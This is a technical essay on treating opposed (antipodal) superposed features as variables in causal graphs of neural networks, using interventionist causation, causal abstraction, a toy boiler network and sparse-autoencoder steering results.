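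A suitable experiment would use features of similar frequency and count how often both are active on the same token. It would measure directions as changes in the activation, for instance by replacing "hot" with "cold" or with a neutral word in otherwise identical sentences. The choice of neutral word matters because it sets the origin for the measurement. "Hot" and "cold" may be in opposite directions from "lukewarm" but in nearly the same direction from "wooden". Hu and colleagues also found that context moves different concepts in different directions, so the experiment would need many sentences for each pair, and several neutral words chosen before measuring the angles.

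## What a causal graph requires of its variables

The obvious causal graph of an antipodal pair has a yes-or-no variable for each feature, although the activation has no separate state for "both on". Whether this makes the graph faulty depends on which part of the network the variables describe and on a condition that philosophers of causation place on the variables of any causal graph.

### Holding the other variables fixed

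On interventionist accounts of causation, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. This simple version misses some causes, because X can affect Y in two ways that cancel out. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but they also prevent pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis. If the two effects are equally strong, giving women the pill won't change how many develop thrombosis. Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, uses this example to explain why researchers have to hold pregnancy fixed to find the pill's direct effect.

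Weslake's general definition in *Exclusion Excluded* (2024) is that X is a direct cause of Y in a graph if some intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold all the remaining variables at some combination of values. This test only makes sense if such combinations are possible. If taking the pill and not being pregnant were the same thing, nobody could vary one while holding the other fixed.

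The philosopher James Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, states the resulting condition, which he calls independent fixability and which is called independent settability here. A set of variables meets it if and only if interventions could set each variable to any of its individually possible values while independent interventions set every other variable to any of its own. If Dᵢ is the set of possible values of variable i, every combination in

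D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

must be a possible setting. Two yes-or-no variables therefore need all four combinations.

A graph that violates the condition can lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose that low-density cholesterol (LDL) causes plaque in the arteries, that high-density cholesterol (HDL) reduces it, and that total cholesterol is the sum of the two. If a graph includes all three as possible causes of plaque, testing LDL's direct effect means holding HDL and the total fixed. But if HDL is 50 and the total is 170, LDL has to be 120. No intervention can vary LDL, so by the definition above it has no direct effect on plaque. Removing the total from the graph solves the problem. Rellihan traces this example to Spirtes and Scheines.

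Weslake's version of the condition is slightly weaker than Woodward's. It requires free combinations only within each proper subset of the variables, meaning any selection that leaves out at least one. This is enough for most tests, because a test of X's effect on Y never sets Y. But the two versions can disagree about a graph with only two variables, such as a room's temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. A thermostat can set either one to any value, so the pair meets Weslake's condition. Every change in one also changes the other, so each would count as a cause of the other unless some further rule excluded them. Woodward's version excludes the pair directly, because 0 °C and 50 °F can't occur together.

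### Which kinds of impossibility matter

McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, quotes Woodward's list of the relations that determine which settings are possible. They include the following:

- **Definition.** Nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying "hello". A variable for each would lack one of the four combinations.
- **Logic and mathematics.** A whole number can't be both odd and even, and a total can't differ from the sum of its parts.
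- **Parts and wholes.** Turning a wheel moves its spokes, so nobody can set the wheel to one position and a spoke to another without breaking the wheel.
- **Supervenience.** A property supervenes on others if it can't change without some change in them. A gas can't change its temperature while all its molecules keep the same kinetic energy.

Supervenience is very common in neural networks. The projection of an activation onto a feature direction supervenes on the individual neurons, so a graph that contains every neuron shouldn't also contain the projection. But a researcher doesn't have to hold the neurons fixed when changing the projection. *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward, 2022) rejects that requirement for higher-level variables in general, because it would imply that they have no effects. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) attributes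 standard arguments against higher-level causes to mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed.

Variables can meet the condition even when some combinations of their values are causally impossible. Woodward notes that in mechanics a particle's positions at different times count as independently settable, although the laws of motion exclude many combinations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the moon's effect on the tides. Perhaps no physical process could change the moon's pull without also affecting the tides in some other way. Newton's theory still clearly determines what would happen if the pull alone changed, and on one view this is enough.

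A combination of values may be possible even if it occurs once in a million inputs or never appears in a training set. It may also be possible before anyone has a way to produce it. For example, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane affects the channels that let ions through, and the resulting currents change the voltage. The two normally vary together, but Hodgkin and Huxley used a new device, the voltage clamp, to hold the voltage at a chosen level whatever the currents were.

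There is some disagreement about whether Woodward's condition covers causal possibility. Rellihan interprets it as doing so, which means two variables would fail the condition if a law of nature prevented anyone from setting them separately. The disagreement rarely matters for a neural network running on a computer, because a researcher can overwrite one stored number and leave another alone.

### One variable or two

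The values of a single variable must exclude one another, while values of different variables must be able to occur together. A variable's values must also be exhaustive, so that one of them always holds. McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* gives the example of a paint chip that is either cyan or scarlet. These two values are exhaustive if the chip comes from a factory that makes only those colours, but not if it could be any colour. Similarly, "heads" and "tails" are exhaustive only if there is always a coin.

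Under these rules, the number of variables a graph should have depends partly on which properties are mutually exclusive. Two properties that can't occur together should be values of one variable, but two that can occur together need separate variables, even if they rarely do.

Whether two events can occur together depends on what the researcher treats as fixed. McDonald describes a train that reaches a station by either the left or the right track, depending on a lever. If the researcher assumes there can be only one train, "left track occupied" and "right track occupied" exclude each other and belong to one variable. If a second train is possible, they can occur together and need two variables.

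Using one variable or two for the tracks affects what counts as a cause. Suppose someone moves the lever to send the train down the right track. With one variable, moving the lever makes no difference to whether the train arrives, since it would have arrived by the left track anyway. With two variables, a standard test holds the left track at its actual value, "empty", so the train's arrival depends on the right track and moving the lever counts as a cause of the arrival. Most people would find this wrong, which is a good reason not to split one variable into two merely because a second train is logically possible.

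The assumption that there is only one coin would be hard to defend for a language model, since some of its input texts are about two coins. A graph of what those texts describe therefore needs separate variables for heads and tails.

### Where the feature variable sits

In the toy autoencoder, "the first feature is on" can describe the input, the activation or a readout. Let F₁ and F₂ be the feature values in the input, H the activation, and R₁ and R₂ the two readouts. The causal graph is

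F₁ → H ← F₂

H → R₁, H → R₂

For an antipodal pair with directions 1 and −1 and biases of zero, the equations are

H = F₁ − F₂

R₁ = ReLU(H)

R₂ = ReLU(−H)

All five variables can be set independently. A researcher can feed the network any two feature values, replace H with any number, and overwrite each readout before a later layer uses it.

The projections of the activation onto the two feature directions, P₁ and P₂, are missing from this graph. In one dimension, they are

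P₁ = H

P₂ = −H

so P₂ is always −P₁. They are two descriptions of one number, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures, and no intervention can make both positive.

| Variables | What makes "both on" exceptional | Can a researcher set both to "on"? |
|---|---|---|
| Input values F₁ and F₂ | The data may never contain it | Yes, by changing the input |
| Projections P₁ and P₂ | It contradicts P₂ = −P₁ | No |
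| Readouts R₁ and R₂ | No value of H produces it | Yes, by overwriting the readouts |

Whether two features are exclusive contingently, by definition or causally therefore depends on which variables represent them. The input values are exclusive only contingently, because the toy autoencoder can take (1, 1) as input even if the training data never contained it. The projections are exclusive by definition. The readouts are exclusive causally, because the weights connect both of them to H with opposite signs.

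The table's first row applies to numbers that a researcher feeds directly into the network. If F₁ and F₂ stand for properties of the world, whether they can be set independently depends on why they are mutually exclusive. "Zebra" and "night" can be set independently, but "odd" and "even" can't, unless the variables represent claims in a text about a number.

Researchers can also create a definitional link by accident. Rellihan argues that if pain is by definition whatever causes avoidance behaviour, then pain and avoidance can't be separate variables in a causal graph. The same problem arises if a researcher defines "feature 1 is present in the activation" as "R₁ is positive" and then draws an arrow from the feature to R₁, because that link holds by definition. To test whether the activation affects the readout, the researcher must describe the activation without mentioning the readout, for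 example by giving the value of H.

### Interference is a causal path

In the five-variable graph, interference follows the path F₁ → H → R₂. Suppose only the second feature is on, with F₂ = 0.8. Then H = −0.8 and R₂ = 0.8. Setting F₁ to 0.5 raises H to −0.3 and lowers R₂ to 0.3. Making the same change while holding H at −0.8 leaves R₂ at 0.8. The whole effect passes through H, so the graph needs no direct arrow from F₁ to R₂.

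When F₂ is 0, R₂ is 0 for every value of F₁, so this effect does not appear. In the anticorrelated data that Elhage and colleagues used, F₂ is always 0 when F₁ is on. A researcher who varied F₁ only within such inputs would conclude that it had no effect on R₂. The interventionist test detects the effect because it only requires R₂ to change for at least one possible combination of the other variables, and R₂ does change when F₂ is 0.8.

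Interference is thus a real causal relationship in the network, even if running the network on the training data never reveals it. Whether it matters in use depends on whether new inputs will contain both features. If the two features are logically incompatible, the path from F₁ to R₂ will never make a difference on a genuine input.

The two readouts have no arrow between them. They exclude each other because they share a cause, H. Similarly, a barometer reading and a storm are correlated because both depend on air pressure, but moving the barometer's needle by hand doesn't cause a storm. Likewise, if H = −0.8, overwriting R₁ with 1 leaves R₂ at 0.8, so both readouts are positive.

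In the recurrent network described earlier, by contrast, two neurons inhibit each other, so the graph needs an arrow in each direction between them. If the inhibition has a strength of 2 and the second neuron receives an external input of 1, holding the first neuron at 1 silences the second. Exclusivity between two units can therefore come from a common cause or from mutual inhibition. Overwriting one unit's activation distinguishes these two causes, but observing that the units are never active together does not.

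### No arrow between projections

An arrow from P₁ to P₂ would be a mistake, although experiments could seem to support it. When a researcher raises P₁ by 0.3, P₂ falls by exactly 0.3 on every input. P₁ falls in the same way when the researcher raises P₂, so the evidence would support an arrow from P₂ to P₁ equally well.

But no mechanism connects P₁ and P₂, because raising P₁ and lowering P₂ are the same change to H. Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, requires that an intervention on X act through a relationship distinct from the one between X and Y. Without such a relationship, no intervention on X with respect to Y is possible. Here the researcher can change P₁ only by changing H, which also changes P₂.

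This mistake is also easy to make with larger activations. Researchers often steer a network by adding a multiple of a feature direction to its activation. If W₁ and W₂ are unit vectors and the cosine of the angle between them is c, adding tW₁ changes the projection onto W₂ by tc. At 120°, adding W₁ lowers that projection by 0.5. This drop follows from the angle, so it would occur even if no later layer used the activation. To learn whether the first feature suppresses the second, researchers have to measure something downstream, such as R₂ or the network's output.

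### What causal abstraction requires

Causal abstraction maps states of the network to states of a simpler causal model. Suppose the simpler model has two yes-or-no variables, A₁ and A₂, one for each feature. The map must be surjective, meaning that every state of the simpler model corresponds to at least one state of the network. Otherwise, the simpler model would allow interventions that have no counterpart in the network.

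A natural map from the activation turns A₁ on if R₁ is positive and A₂ on if R₂ is positive. No value of H makes both readouts positive, so this map never produces "both" and isn't surjective. With a positive bias, the missing state would be "neither".

The map has to match the effects of interventions as well as cover all the states. Relabelling can easily make it surjective, but doesn't change how the network behaves. For example, a researcher could label values of H between 0.4 and 0.6 as "both" and leave the other labels unchanged. H = 0.5 would still produce readouts of 0.5 and 0, which represent the first feature at half strength. Under an intervention that set both variables to "on", the simpler model would therefore predict two active readouts, but the network would produce one.

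Constructive abstraction, a stricter form of the theory that Geiger and colleagues developed, also requires each variable of the simpler model to correspond to its own part of the network, with no overlap between parts. A₁ and A₂ would therefore need separate parts of the activation, but an antipodal pair has only one number. This problem would remain even if the map were surjective.

Splitting H into its positive and negative parts, ReLU(H) and ReLU(−H), doesn't produce two variables that can be set independently, because they can't both be above zero.

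A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with two opposite latents adds two independently settable variables between the original activation and the rebuilt one, but different settings can still produce the same rebuilt activation. The SAE would compute the coefficients z₁ = ReLU(H) and z₂ = ReLU(−H), then rebuild the activation as z₁ − z₂. A researcher can overwrite both coefficients, but setting both to 1 rebuilds an activation of 0, the same as setting both to 0.

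A model with two separate variables can be accurate for the two readout units even though it is inaccurate for the activation that causes them. If A₁ and A₂ correspond to the readout units, each variable has its own part of the network, and overwriting the units can produce all four states. The model's graph should still show the readouts' common cause, because otherwise the model will fail to predict that ordinary inputs never turn on both.

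### Why a pair at 120° is different

Two features at 120° occupy a plane, so the activation has two numbers. Let W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), and let the features have values a and b. The activation is

h₁ = a − 0.5b

h₂ = 0.87b

As explained earlier, nothing collides at this angle, but the first number depends on both features. Causal abstraction allows a researcher to rewrite the activation in new coordinates before assigning parts of it to variables, as long as the change is reversible. Here suitable coordinates are

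a = h₁ + 0.58h₂

b = 1.15h₂

Each feature now has its own coordinate, and a researcher can set either one without changing the other. These coordinates are oblique, meaning their axes aren't at right angles.

A rotation can't do the same because it keeps the axes perpendicular. For each coordinate to depend on only one feature, one axis must be perpendicular to W₂ and the other to W₁. Because W₁ and W₂ aren't perpendicular, these two axes aren't either. A rotation can therefore isolate one feature, but the other coordinate will mix both.

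This matters because researchers often look for a network's variables by rotating its activations and swapping one coordinate between inputs. In the example, h₂ depends only on the second feature, so a researcher might treat h₁ as the first. Copying h₁ = 1 from an input with only the first feature into an input with only the second gives (1, 0.87), which corresponds to b = 1 and a = 1.5 instead of the intended a = 1. Copying h₁ = 0.5 from an input with both features into an empty input gives a = 0.5. With the oblique coordinates, both swaps would give a = 1.

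Some interference remains after the features are separated in this way. Each of the network's original readouts still subtracts half of the other feature's value, so the graph needs arrows from each feature's coordinate to both readouts. But these are ordinary arrows, and a researcher can set the two coordinates independently. At 180°, no change of coordinates makes this possible, because both features lie on one axis.

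A later layer could also undo the interference, as the second decoder described earlier does. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two readouts before the ReLU, each computed by its own unit. The decoder recovers the second feature as

b = (r₂ + 0.5r₁)/0.75

Raising the first feature by 1 lowers the decoder's output by 2/3 through r₂ and raises it by 2/3 through r₁, so the two effects cancel, as the pill's two effects on thrombosis do. If a researcher holds r₁ fixed, however, the same increase lowers the output by 2/3, which is the interference that the effect through r₁ normally cancels.

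## Three ways to treat opposed features in a causal graph

No change of coordinates separates the two features of an antipodal pair, so anyone drawing a causal graph of the pair has to decide how to treat the case where both features are on. They can merge the features into one variable, keep two variables and forbid that case, or keep two variables and allow every combination.

Suppose a small network reads reports from a boiler room. F₁ measures how strongly a report says that the pressure is too high, and F₂ how strongly it says that the pressure is too low. The network stores the two as an antipodal pair and uses the readouts to move a relief valve and sound an alarm:

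H = F₁ − F₂

R₁ = ReLU(H), R₂ = ReLU(−H)

Valve = R₁ − R₂

Alarm = R₁ + R₂

Positive values open the valve and negative values close it. A report of high pressure at strength 0.8 gives 0.8 for both the valve and the alarm. A report of low pressure at the same strength gives −0.8 for the valve and 0.8 for the alarm. One boiler can't have both problems at once, but a report could cover two boilers, one with each problem. If both problems are equally strong in the report, H is 0, so the valve doesn't move and the alarm stays silent.

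### Merging the features into one variable

The simplest graph has a single variable S for the activation. S can be a signed number equal to H, or it can have just three values: low, none and high. With a signed number, the outputs become

Valve = S

Alarm = |S|

These equations hold for every value of H, and every value of S corresponds to an activation, so the map from the network to the simpler model is surjective again.

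Geiger and colleagues describe a property of interventions that also favours a single variable. The order doesn't matter when a researcher sets two different variables, but when they set the same variable twice, the second setting replaces the first. Setting the activation to "too high" (H = 1) and then to "too low" (H = −1) leaves H at −1, while the reverse order leaves it at 1, so the two settings behave like two values of one variable. This test only works if the researcher overwrites the activation. Adding the two feature directions to it gives the same result in either order, which could wrongly suggest two variables.

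Geiger and colleagues merge an opposed pair in a worked example, although the example isn't about superposition. Their network finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and outputs half their sum. For 5 and 3, the units are 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5. The first two units are never both positive, so they can become one yes-or-no variable for whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The simpler model outputs x₁ if it is and x₂ if it isn't.

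A merged variable has to keep every distinction that affects later variables. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, warn against replacing several variables with their sum if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give the example of early heart disease studies, which treated total cholesterol as a cause and reached contradictory results because one diet can raise the total through harmful LDL and another through beneficial HDL.

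The three-valued version of S has this problem because H = 0.2 and H = 0.9 both count as "high" but move the valve by different amounts. The signed number avoids it. If the network controlled only an alarm with one volume, S would need only two values, "normal" and "abnormal".

As with the train and the two tracks, whether to merge the features depends on which situations are possible. High and low pressure can be values of one variable for a single boiler, but not for a report about two boilers, since one may have high pressure while the other has low pressure.

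### Objections to merging

The main objection to merging is that S has no value for "both", so nobody can use the model to ask what would happen if both features were on. But merging the features in the activation doesn't require merging them in the input. The graph

F₁ → S ← F₂

still has all four combinations of inputs, and S = F₁ − F₂ correctly predicts that equally strong reports of both problems have the same effect as a report of neither. The objection does succeed against a graph that merges the inputs too, because such a graph would hide the silent alarm.

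Merging can also join features that share only an axis, such as abstract algebra and marine biology. The resulting variable looks artificial, but interventionist theories of causation do little to exclude it. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, points out that these theories allow almost anything that can take two values to be a variable.

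In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) explains what is wrong with some of these variables. Suppose a pigeon pecks whenever it sees red, is tickled, or is offered food. A variable that is on in any of these cases predicts the pecking perfectly. But turning it off means preventing all three, so the variable gives no information about what would happen if someone changed only the colour.

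A merged topic variable has a similar problem. Changing its value from marine biology to abstract algebra removes one topic and adds another, and either change could explain a difference in the output. This matters less for a single boiler, whose pressure must stop being too high before it can become too low.

A defender of merging can reply that S describes a number in the network, and that the arrows from F₁ and F₂ represent the separate effects of the two topics on it. This seems right, but S should then have a neutral name such as "axis 12", because calling it "topic" would suggest that the network treats the two topics as alternatives.

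Larger sets of mutually exclusive features are harder to merge into one variable because they don't fit on a line. A variable with eleven values, one for each of ten exclusive features and one for "none", would omit the forbidden combinations, even though the activation distinguishes all but one of them from every allowed state when the features form a regular simplex. A variable whose values are points in a nine-dimensional space would keep those combinations, but it would be nearly the same as the activation itself.

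### Keeping two variables and forbidding "both"

Sometimes it is useful to include both features in the graph as separate variables. One team might study the boiler network with a probe that measures H, while another uses two SAE latents, one for each direction. To combine their results, they need a graph that contains all three variables and the relations between them. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends causal models to handle such cases, including those where researchers describe the same system in different units.

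Their main example is the cholesterol case from earlier, where

LDL + HDL = TOT

A standard causal model can't enforce this equation, because it lets someone set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180. Treating the sum as an ordinary causal equation for the total doesn't help, because an intervention on the total would replace that equation.

A causal model with constraints has variables, equations and a set of permitted states. A solution must be a permitted state that satisfies the equations. Some variables may have no equation. For example, total cholesterol can get its value from a constraint alone, so if someone raises LDL, the total rises by the same amount.

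Setting the total is more difficult. Suppose a patient's diet fixes LDL at 120 and HDL at 70. (The full example also includes a third kind of cholesterol.) If we then set the total to 200, the equations have no solution, because LDL and HDL still add up to 190. Any claim about the result is vacuously true, including both "plaque would increase" and "plaque would decrease".

Beckers and colleagues therefore add an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation, so that only the constraint limits its value. With the total set to 200, there are three possibilities:

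- Disconnecting LDL raises it to 130 and leaves HDL at 70, which increases plaque.
- Disconnecting HDL raises it to 80 and leaves LDL at 120, which reduces plaque.
- Disconnecting both allows any two values that add up to 200, so the effect on plaque is ambiguous.

The same method works for the boiler network. Let A₁ and A₂ be yes-or-no variables for whether the activation represents "too high" and "too low", and permit every state except both on. A report of high pressure turns A₁ on and A₂ off. If a researcher then turns A₂ on, the equation for A₁ still keeps A₁ on, so there is no solution. If the researcher also disconnects A₁, its only permitted value is off, so the valve closes. In the network, this corresponds to overwriting H with −1.

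Disconnecting A₁ causes a different problem if the researcher sets A₂ to off, because A₁ could then be either on or off. The signed projections of the activation don't have this problem because their constraint, P₂ = −P₁, gives exactly one value of P₁ for every value of P₂.

### Which variable gives way

The cholesterol example also shows the main drawback of constraints, which is that setting one variable has no definite effect until the researcher specifies which of the others should change. The researcher has to make this choice only for sets larger than an antipodal pair, because a pair has only one other variable.

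Take three features whose directions form a triangle. The directions add up to zero, so the projections satisfy

P₁ + P₂ + P₃ = 0

If only the third feature is on, at 0.8, the projections are −0.4, −0.4 and 0.8. A researcher who wants to raise P₁ to 0.2 could add 0.6 times the first feature's direction, which changes the projections to 0.2, −0.7 and 0.5. They could instead move the activation at right angles to the second feature's direction, which changes them to 0.2, −0.4 and 0.2. The third feature's readout differs between the two cases, so "set P₁ to 0.2" doesn't fully specify the intervention.

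Beckers and colleagues would see this as a strength of their method, because choosing which variables to disconnect specifies how the intervention works. Their example is a point in a plane. Sliding it sideways, moving it along the line through it and the origin, and rotating it around the origin can all change its horizontal coordinate, but each keeps a different quantity fixed and so requires disconnecting different variables.

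This reply is convincing for neural networks, where researchers know exactly how they changed the activation and only have to report it. A paper that describes an experiment as "turning on feature 1" without saying what happened to the overlapping features leaves out part of the intervention.

A more serious mistake is to constrain the wrong variables. P₂ = −P₁ always holds in the activation, but the inputs F₁ and F₂ can both be positive. If a researcher forbids that combination, the causal model has no solution for the report about two boilers, so it makes no useful prediction about the network's response, which is to leave the alarm silent.

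### Restricting the interventions instead of the states

A related method limits which interventions the model includes. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with two light bulbs, where a person can remove the bulbs but can't reach the switch. Their model therefore includes interventions that turn off one or both bulbs, but none that turn a bulb on.

Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as those "that we care about". In one of their examples, 99 voters form three groups, and the simpler model contains only each group's total. Running an advertisement has a clear counterpart in that model, but changing voter 3's vote does not. The researcher therefore allows interventions on the advertisements and not on individual voters. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes the general purpose of such restrictions as keeping only the interventions that can be abstracted.

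Suppose researchers overwrite H in the boiler network only with 1, 0 or −1. These interventions correspond to setting A₁ and A₂ jointly to "high only", "neither" or "low only". None corresponds to "both". There is also no intervention that corresponds to setting A₁ alone, because every value of H determines both variables. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives a similar example in which setting one low-level variable to 1, 2 or 3 sets a pair of high-level variables to (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0).

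This restriction may be enough to justify a model with two variables, depending on the definition of abstraction. Rubenstein and colleagues require every allowed intervention on the simpler model to have a counterpart in the network with matching effects. They don't require the network to reach every state of the simpler model, so a model with A₁ and A₂ can qualify. Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition also requires the map from network states to model states to be surjective. The model still fails this requirement because no network state maps to "both".

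Restricting the interventions therefore doesn't repair surjectivity by itself. The researcher also has to remove "both" from the possible states, as a constraint does. Beckers and colleagues connect the two methods by suggesting that a disallowed intervention is one with no solution.

The restriction also prevents researchers from finding out whether one feature changes the effect of the other. They can measure the effect of A₁ while A₂ is off by comparing "high only" with "neither", but they can't measure it while A₂ is on.

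### Leaving the variables separate

A researcher can instead allow all four combinations and record what the network does. The activation of an antipodal pair can't hold all four, but the inputs and the readouts can. In the boiler network, setting both inputs to 1 has a different effect from setting both readouts to 1. Feeding in F₁ = F₂ = 1 gives H = 0, so both outputs are 0. Overwriting the readouts with R₁ = R₂ = 1 gives 0 for the valve but 2 for the alarm.

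Setting both readouts to 1 is a legitimate intervention even though the network would never do it by itself, and it is easy to carry out. Geiger and colleagues emphasise that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's parts with perfect precision, unlike those of a brain or an economy.

The best argument for separate variables is that the missing combination may be the only one that distinguishes two mechanisms. Suppose nobody knows how the network computes its alarm, and there are three candidates:

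| Rule for the alarm | Only R₁ is 1 | Only R₂ is 1 | Both are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the readouts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Larger of the readouts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute difference between the readouts | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary inputs cannot distinguish these rules, because at most one readout is ever positive, but overwriting both readouts with positive values can. The readouts cancel only under the absolute-difference rule, so that is the only rule under which the later part of the network itself opposes the two features.

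Massidda, Geiger and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions*, found a similar ambiguity in the theory of abstraction. Their detailed model has two whole numbers that are never both odd, and their simpler model records only whether each number is even. They then change the detailed model so that a third variable is the sum of the two numbers. In the simpler model, the rule for when the sum is even could be "both numbers are even" or "the numbers are both even or both odd". The two rules differ only when both numbers are odd. The second rule is correct, since 3 + 5 = 8, but it can be told apart from the first only in a state that never occurs. The paper removes the ambiguity with a stricter definition, which requires the models to agree on states that never occur as well.

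### Responses to states the network never saw

The main objection to keeping the variables separate is that the later layers' response to two positive readouts may be an artefact. These layers never received that input during training, so the loss didn't favour any particular response.

For example, suppose the alarm is a linear unit with no bias. It needs a weight of 1 on R₁ to sound correctly for high pressure and a weight of 1 on R₂ to sound correctly for low pressure, so it must output 2 when both are on. That output follows from the unit's linearity and isn't evidence that the network has learned to treat two problems as twice as serious as one.

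One reply is that the response is still a fact about the network, whatever produced it. This is a good reply for the inputs, because a report about two boilers might arrive after training and would affect the alarm. It is weaker for the readouts, because no value of H, and so no input, can make both of them positive. The result therefore applies only to the later layers in isolation.

Researchers can also check how much the response depends on chance by training the network from many random starting points, with later layers flexible enough to learn any of the three rules in the table. If the response to "both" varied widely across runs, it would probably be an artefact. If the readouts nearly always cancelled, that would be some evidence that the training or the architecture favours exclusion, although researchers would still need to find out which.

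### Choosing a treatment

The three treatments conflict only when they describe the same part of the network or the world. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using one name, such as "too high", for variables in different places. A single graph can keep F₁ and F₂ separate, merge the features into H, and separate them again as R₁ and R₂.

Even then, the choice depends on whether "both" is a meaningful query. It isn't meaningful for a single boiler, because no situation would count as "both". A report can describe two boilers or contradict itself about one, so the query is meaningful there. For the activation, the query is meaningful only if it asks what happens when the input contains both features.

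The choice also depends on how later layers use the two sides. A signed variable is enough if all the effects of both sides come from H, even if the valve and the alarm respond to H differently. But if a researcher wants to block the path from R₁ to the alarm while leaving R₂ intact, the graph needs both readouts. It also needs both if the readouts may receive different inputs from elsewhere in the network, since they could then be on together.

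The geometry can be misleading about what later layers use. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle, which suggests a single variable with twelve values.

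Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying intermediate activations from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but their activations led the model to output different numbers. A variable with twelve values, one for each month, would have merged these two states, which the model represents differently at that stage.

The table below gives a reasonable default for each case.

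| What the graph describes | Treatment | What happens to "both" |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure of one boiler | Merge into one variable | It isn't a possible state |
| Reports that may cover several boilers | Leave separate | It is an ordinary input to test |
| The activation of an antipodal pair | Merge into a signed number | No activation represents it separately from "neither" |
| The same activation, with both features named | Constrain the projections | It has no solution unless another variable gives way |
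| Only the effects of overwriting the activation with chosen values | Restrict the interventions | The model doesn't cover it |
| Readouts that later layers use | Leave separate | Overwriting both readouts tests it |
| A simplex of three or more features | Constrain the projections, or use a variable with several dimensions | Most combinations remain distinct |

In a language model, researchers often don't know which row applies, because they have found two opposed directions but not the layers that read them. It is then safer to start with separate variables for the inputs and for any readouts they can identify. They can merge the variables later if experiments show that only the difference between the features matters. If they merge them from the start, no intervention in the graph could show that the merger was a mistake.

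## What interventions on opposed features show

An intervention meant to change one of two opposed features can change both. Suppose two features with values 0.8 and 0.3 share an antipodal axis, so h = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and only the first reads as on. If a researcher adds one unit of the second feature to the activation, h becomes −0.5. The first readout falls from 0.5 to 0, and the second rises from 0 to 0.5.

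| Amount of feature 2 added | h | Readout of feature 1 | Readout of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Adding the first 0.5 units of feature 2's direction only turns feature 1 off, and feature 2 starts to turn on after that. An experiment that stopped at 0.4 would suggest that the direction suppresses feature 1 but does not activate feature 2. Bringing feature 2's readout to 1 takes 1.5 units, because the first 0.5 cancels feature 1.

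If the directions were 120° apart, the same edit would lower the first readout from 0.65 to 0.15 and raise the second from 0 to 0.9, leaving both on. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes this problem in language models, where changing one feature also changes the influence of others whose directions align with it. The problem is most extreme when two features have antipodal directions.

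### Two latents that cancel

Using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a separate coefficient for each of two opposite latents does not avoid the problem, because setting both coefficients to 1 reconstructs the same activation as setting both to 0. A graph over the latents therefore has a "both" state that the network can't distinguish from "neither". The researcher can forbid that state with a constraint or merge the two coefficients into one by taking their difference.

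In a trained SAE the cancellation is rarely perfect. Two directions of length 1 with cosine c add up to a vector of length

√(2 + 2c)

which is 0.45 for a cosine of −0.9 and 0.14 for −0.99. This remainder is at right angles to the difference between the two directions, so it contains nothing of the contrast between them. If setting both latents to 1 does change the network's output, the remainder caused the change, and it would be a mistake to describe the result as the network's response to both features.

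### One latent for two features

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested edits of this kind on a toy autoencoder with 32 independent features and 8 dimensions. The autoencoder represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten. Two SAEs with 128 latents each learned to reconstruct its activations. One worked well and had at most four active latents per input, while the other was deliberately degraded and had up to thirteen.

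The audit matched each feature to the latent with the highest cosine, ignoring the sign, and then intervened on that latent in two ways. Ablation starts from inputs where only the target feature is on and sets the latent to zero. Steering starts from inputs where the target is off and forces the latent to a fixed value, positive or negative depending on which way the latent points. Both edits pass through the toy model's real output stage, and both get a score:

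specificity = change in the target's output / average absolute change in the other outputs

The change is a drop for ablation and a rise for steering. A specificity of 1 means the edit affected the target no more than it affected everything else.

In the well-trained SAE, features 1 and 8 shared latent 78, as features 0 and 5 shared a latent in the earlier example. The latent's absolute cosine similarity with feature 8 was above 0.999. It was active on every sample of feature 1, and ablating it there had a specificity of 535. It was never active on samples of feature 8, so ablating it on those samples had no effect. But setting it to a negative value raised feature 8's output with a specificity of 310, compared with a median steering specificity of 38 for that SAE.

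| SAE | Latents | Opposed features | Steering specificity for the feature that never activates the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 78 | 1 and 8 | 310 |
| Well trained | 22 | 0 and 5 | 203 |
| Degraded | 22, 21 and 39 | 0 and 5, 1 and 8, 4 and 2 | 143 to 261 |

The audit counts these as five antipodal pairs, although they involve only three different pairs of features. In all five, a researcher who used the latent to monitor the second feature would always miss it, but could still use the latent to turn that feature on.

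This supports merging the two features into one signed number when the graph describes the activation. A yes-or-no variable for "latent 78 is active" would leave out feature 8. The inputs still need separate variables, because the features were independent and sometimes occurred together.

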